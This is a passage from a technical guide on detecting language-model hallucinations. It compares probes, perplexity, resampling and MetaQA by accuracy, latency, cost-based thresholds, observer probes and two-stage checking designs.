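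A fair comparison runs every detector on the same answers with the same labels, but no published test does this for both CLAP and MetaQA. The closest is the OpenHalDet benchmark, in which Li and colleagues compared probes, resampling and simple uncertainty measures. The table gives some of their average AUCs on eight question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Access | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
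| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction model) | Black-box | 0.737 | 0.626 |
| Perplexity | Grey-box | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | Grey-box | 0.716 | 0.769 |
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | 0.625 | 0.590 |
| SAPLMA | White-box | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| ICR Probe | White-box | 0.607 | 0.606 |

SAPLMA, one of the oldest probes, did best of these six on both models. The ICR Probe also uses the model's internals but did worse than perplexity, so white-box access does not guarantee better detection. On news summaries, no detector reached 0.70 on any of the four models in the main test.

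The comparison favours trained probes in one respect, because Li and colleagues trained and tested them on the same datasets, using 60% of each for training and another 20% for testing. Resampling used only five samples. None of the published AUCs is below 0.5, so the benchmark appears to reverse a detector's scores whenever that raises its AUC. This would inflate the AUCs of the weakest detectors, perhaps including the ICR Probe.

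With little training data, the ranking of detectors can change. Li and colleagues measured running costs on at most 100 answers from each of four datasets, with about 60 per dataset for training and 20 for testing. In those runs, SAPLMA's AUC averaged 0.583 and perplexity's averaged 0.773. The small test sets make these figures rough, but the gap is large.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a similar pattern with 500 trivia questions. The average probability of the answer's tokens beat a linear probe for all five of their models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC was 0.752 for the average probability and 0.671 for the probe. (The abstract gives somewhat larger gaps than the results table.) The probe used activations only from the end of the prompt and the first four tokens of the answer, so a probe on the exact answer token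 might have done better.

A developer who can get token probabilities should start with perplexity, and switch to a probe once there are enough labelled answers to show that the probe does better. Perplexity can't give a warning before the model starts writing, because there are no answer probabilities yet. A probe can, and at that point the one on Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.630, which is weak but might be enough to decide when to look something up.

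### How long the user waits

A probe adds a small calculation to a forward pass that the model has already run. Salehmohamed and colleagues found that the probe took a few milliseconds per answer, compared with more than four seconds to generate the answer.

Yang and colleagues report how many tokens MetaQA uses but not how long it takes, so its delay has to be estimated. Its three rounds (answer, mutate, verify) must run in sequence. Suppose the model generates 50 tokens a second and each call takes 0.3 seconds to start. Suppose also that the answer and each mutation are 20 tokens long and each verdict is 5.

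| Round | Output | Time with parallel calls | Time with one call after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | One sentence | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Mutate | Five rewordings and five negations | 2.3 s | 4.6 s |
| Verify | Ten verdicts | 0.4 s | 4.0 s |
| Total | | 3.4 s | 9.3 s |

Yang and colleagues' published algorithm makes its calls one after another, but the method doesn't require this. With parallel calls, most of the remaining delay comes from writing the mutations. Requesting each mutation in a separate call would cut the total to 1.8 seconds, although the model might then write the same sentence several times. The delay is much longer for a model that reasons before it replies. If it produces 500 tokens of reasoning per call, each round takes another 10 seconds.

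SelfCheckGPT, which resamples answers, can be faster than MetaQA even though it uses slightly more tokens. The extra answers depend only on the question, so the software can generate them at the same time as the original. SelfCheckGPT then needs only one more round for the judgements, which takes about 0.4 seconds under the same assumptions. This requires enough hardware to generate all the answers at once.

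The measured times are longer on a single graphics processor. For Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues report 4.4 seconds per answer for both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, almost all of it spent generating five samples. Asking the model about its own answer took 1.7 seconds, while perplexity and SAPLMA took about 0.05. These times seem to leave out the time spent generating the original answer. They are also inconsistent, because one method that needs the same five samples is listed at only 0.05 seconds.

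### What a flag is worth

The share of flags that are right depends on how often the model makes things up, as well as on the detector (section 1). The best probe that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72% of invented entities in long answers at a false positive rate of 10%. Suppose that it checks 1,000 entities, of which 5% are invented:

- It catches 72% of the 50 invented entities, or 36.
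- It also flags 10% of the 950 sound ones, or 95.
- Only 36 of the 131 flags, or 27%, are right.

If 20% of the entities are invented, the same probe catches 144 of 200 and wrongly flags 80 of 800, so 64% of its flags are right. Half are right when about 12% of the entities are invented. In general, if p is the share of invented entities:

precision = recall × p ÷ (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

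Error rates of 5% and 20% are both realistic. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon gave false answers to just under 5% of the questions and Claude Opus 5.5 to about 17%, although the benchmark tests short answers to hard questions rather than entities in long texts.

With about 14 entities in each answer, 1,000 entities come from roughly 71 answers. At the 5% error rate, a reader would see almost two flags per answer, and nearly three-quarters of them would be wrong. Many people would soon ignore the flags. But text without a flag is more reliable, since only 14 of the 869 unflagged entities, or 1.6%, are invented.

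These figures are approximate, because Claude's labels contain errors and the 10% rate ignores flags on words between entities (section 5).

### Setting the threshold from costs

Developers often pick the threshold that gives the highest F1, but F1 takes no account of what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a missed hallucination and A the cost of a false alarm. If a score q were the true probability of a hallucination, leaving the answer alone would cost q × M on average, and flagging it would cost (1 − q) × A. Flagging is cheaper when:

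q > A ÷ (A + M)

If a miss costs $50 and a false alarm costs $10 of someone's time, the threshold should be 10/60, or 0.17.

However, most detectors' scores are not true probabilities. When Salehmohamed and colleagues ran five probes on the same 50 answers, the probes' average scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.55, so at least some of these averages must have been far from the real share of hallucinations. On a larger test set, the threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, depending on the probe.

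The safer method is to run the detector on labelled answers, count the mistakes at each threshold and add up their costs. The next table shows the results for the crude detector from section 1, which gives only three different scores. The first set has 20 hallucinations among 100 answers, and the second has 20 among 400.

| Threshold | Cost with 20 wrong out of 100 | Cost with 20 wrong out of 400 |
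|---|---|---|
| No flags at all | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $540 | $690 |
| 0.5 | $400 | $1,150 |
| 0.1 (flags everything) | $800 | $3,800 |

The best threshold is 0.5 when 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and 0.9 when 20 of 400 are. In the second case, a threshold of 0.5 would cost more than having no detector. A company that moves to a more accurate model should choose its threshold again, even if the detector works as well as before. The labelled answers used to choose it must contain about the same share of errors as real use. A test set that is half hallucinations, as many are, leads to a threshold that is too low.

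Comparing how bad misses and false alarms are can also show that a detector isn't worth using. In the set of 100 answers, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches four more hallucinations and adds 60 false alarms. If a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold is worthwhile, and the best policy is to check every answer.

A detector that doesn't produce scores involves the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, compared rules for combining lookups in three sources. Flagging every citation that at least one source failed to confirm caught 84% of the bad citations but also flagged 73% of the good ones. Flagging only citations that all three sources failed to confirm caught 25% of the bad ones and flagged 5% of the good ones.

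### Probing a closed model's text

Obeso and colleagues showed that an entity probe can check another model's text (section 5), so customers of closed models can use such a probe too. *Grounding Probes*, published in October 2026, applies the same idea to answers based on documents and calls the model that reads them the observer. It presents the idea as new, although Tan and colleagues had also used it earlier.

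The detector works as follows:

1. Software joins the documents, the question and the finished answer into one text and runs it through the observer once. The observer writes nothing.
2. It takes the activations of the answer's tokens at one middle layer and averages them.
3. It rescales the average and compresses it to 512 numbers.
4. A logistic regression turns these into the probability that some part of the answer has no support in the documents.

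The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth and tested it on another 2,700. Six models had written the answers, including the closed models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894, so even the smallest observer did nearly as well as the largest. In cross-validation, probes that used only the second-last token scored at least 0.10 lower than probes that averaged over tokens.

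These AUCs mix tasks and models with very different error rates, which makes detection look easier. The best observer's AUC averaged 0.859 within a single task and 0.857 within a single model's answers. It dropped much less than ReDeEP's did on the same benchmark, so the probe isn't just recognising the task. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data changed the AUC by at most about 0.02.

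The results are less convincing for accurate models. About 9% of GPT-4's answers contained something unsupported. For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.811 and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.40. If recall were 70%, that F1 would mean about 28% of the flags were right. The developer would need to set a new threshold for such a model. All six models date from 2023, so it is unclear how well the probe works on the subtler mistakes of current models.

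The same study also compared probing a model with asking it for a verdict, which is what MetaQA does. The researchers asked each observer whether any part of the answer lacked support, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The AUC was between 0.42 and 0.73, at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same observer. This suggests that a verdict can leave out information that the activations contain. However, the probe had 15,090 training examples, while the question used a single untuned prompt. The comparison also doesn't test MetaQA itself, which asks about several versions of each claim.

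Checking one answer on an A100 graphics processor took 60 milliseconds with the smallest observer and 198 with the largest. That is slower than a probe on the model's own activations, but the delay is still hardly noticeable. However, the operator has to keep the observer exactly as it was in training. When the researchers accidentally used a different numerical precision, the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

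*Grounding Probes* covers only English answers that come with documents, in texts of fewer than 4,096 tokens. Its probes can't show whether a claim is true if the documents don't mention it. For plain factual questions, the entity probes are the better example to follow. In either case, as *Mycelium* notes, an observer model's activations are a different signal from those of the model that wrote the answer, so researchers should report results from the two separately.

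### Using an open model throughout

The other way to get white-box access is to use a model whose weights anyone can download. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap may be larger in practice, because *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

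A few months' lag in general ability doesn't necessarily mean more hallucinations, because the hallucination rate also depends on how often a model declines to answer. But suppose that a closed model gets 5% of answers wrong and an open one gets 8% wrong, and that a probe on either has a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 answers:

| Setup | Wrong answers without a flag | Correct answers with a flag |
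|---|---|---|
| Closed model, no detector | 50 | 0 |
| Open model with its own probe | 22 | 92 |
| Closed model with an observer | 14 | 95 |

The open model with a probe lets through fewer errors than the closed model alone, but the closed model with an observer lets through the fewest. This comparison assumes that probes work equally well on other models' text, which is roughly right, since Obeso and colleagues found they performed only slightly worse. Better hallucination detection is therefore a weak reason to give up a more accurate closed model. Stronger reasons to choose an open model include keeping confidential text in-house and flagging tokens as they appear without running a second model.

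### Sending only suspicious answers to a slower check

A fast detector can score every answer, and a slow one can then check only the answers that the fast one flags. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends this arrangement and judges it by coverage, the share of requests that get an answer, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A probe with an AUC of about 0.83 and a deliberately low threshold can flag roughly 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones. At those rates it flags 350 answers, of which 80 are wrong and 270 are correct.

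The slow check could be MetaQA, which caught 46% of GPT-4o's wrong answers on TruthfulQA and flagged 3.6% of its correct ones, or a web search by a strong model. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the wrong entities and flagged 16% of the correct ones, which gives a rough idea of how well the search would work on whole answers. The table assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes and that the software withholds any answer the last stage flags.

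| Design | Slow checks | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers withheld | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10.0% |
| Probe alone | 0 | 80 | 270 | 65% | 3.1% |
| MetaQA on every answer | 1,000 | 46 | 32 | 92% | 5.9% |
| Search on every answer | 1,000 | 81 | 142 | 78% | 2.5% |
| Probe, then MetaQA | 350 | 37 | 10 | 95% | 6.6% |
| Probe, then search | 350 | 64 | 43 | 89% | 4.0% |

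Adding the search to the probe raises coverage from 65% to 89%, while selective risk rises only from 3.1% to 4.0%. MetaQA is a worse second stage here because it passes more than half of the wrong answers that the probe flagged. It would suit a service whose main goal is to avoid withholding correct answers.

MetaQA uses about fifteen times the tokens of a plain answer. For 1,000 answers, running it on every one takes as many tokens as 15,000 plain answers. Running it on only 350 takes about 5,900, including the 650 left unchecked. With parallel calls, the check adds 2.7 seconds for about a third of users and almost nothing for the rest.

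The probe and MetaQA probably won't make independent mistakes. If both tend to miss the same plausible errors, the probe will let through fewer of the errors that MetaQA would have caught, but the two may also raise the same false alarms. A developer can't work out the combined system's performance from the separate results, and so needs to test the complete system on labelled answers. The probe's threshold needs the most careful setting, because the slower MetaQA check isn't run on answers that the probe lets through.

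*HALLMARK* reports results for a system of this kind. Its fast stage settled 882 of 1,119 citations and passed the other 237 to a model with search tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 84 of those unresolved, and GPT-5.4 left 22. The operator then has to decide whether to treat unresolved citations as bad. Treating them as bad with Sonnet brought recall close to 100% but raised the false positive rate by a few percentage points.

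A two-stage detector doesn't always beat a one-stage detector. *Grounding Probes* tested a system that scored every answer with a small text classifier and used the probe's score instead when the classifier was uncertain. AUC rose by 0.019 to 0.029 over the classifier alone, but the best F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042. The two detectors' scores had different distributions, so no single threshold suited both. Giving each stage its own threshold might have avoided this. Averaging the two scores for every answer worked better, raising the AUC from 0.864 to 0.924 with the largest observer. A two-stage design makes sense when one check takes much more time or compute than the other, but when both take a fraction of a second, there is little reason not to run both on every answer.

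Changing the activations is not a reliable substitute for the slow check. Roy and colleagues pushed activations along the direction their probe had found, in seven models and at six strengths, and corrected no wrong answers. They intervened at only one layer and one position, so a broader intervention might do better, as Li and colleagues' did on TruthfulQA (section 3).

### From the laboratory to a live service

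The studies of entity probes, MetaQA and *Grounding Probes* report laboratory tests, not results from a live service. The technical report on Ant Group's SingProbe also gives only test results, although SingProbe runs inside common serving software.

A company can test a detector itself by running it for a few weeks without showing users the flags. People then label a random sample of flagged answers, which gives the precision, and a random sample of unflagged ones, which shows how many errors the detector misses. The second sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of unflagged answers are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain only about four errors, too few to tell a good detector from a mediocre one.
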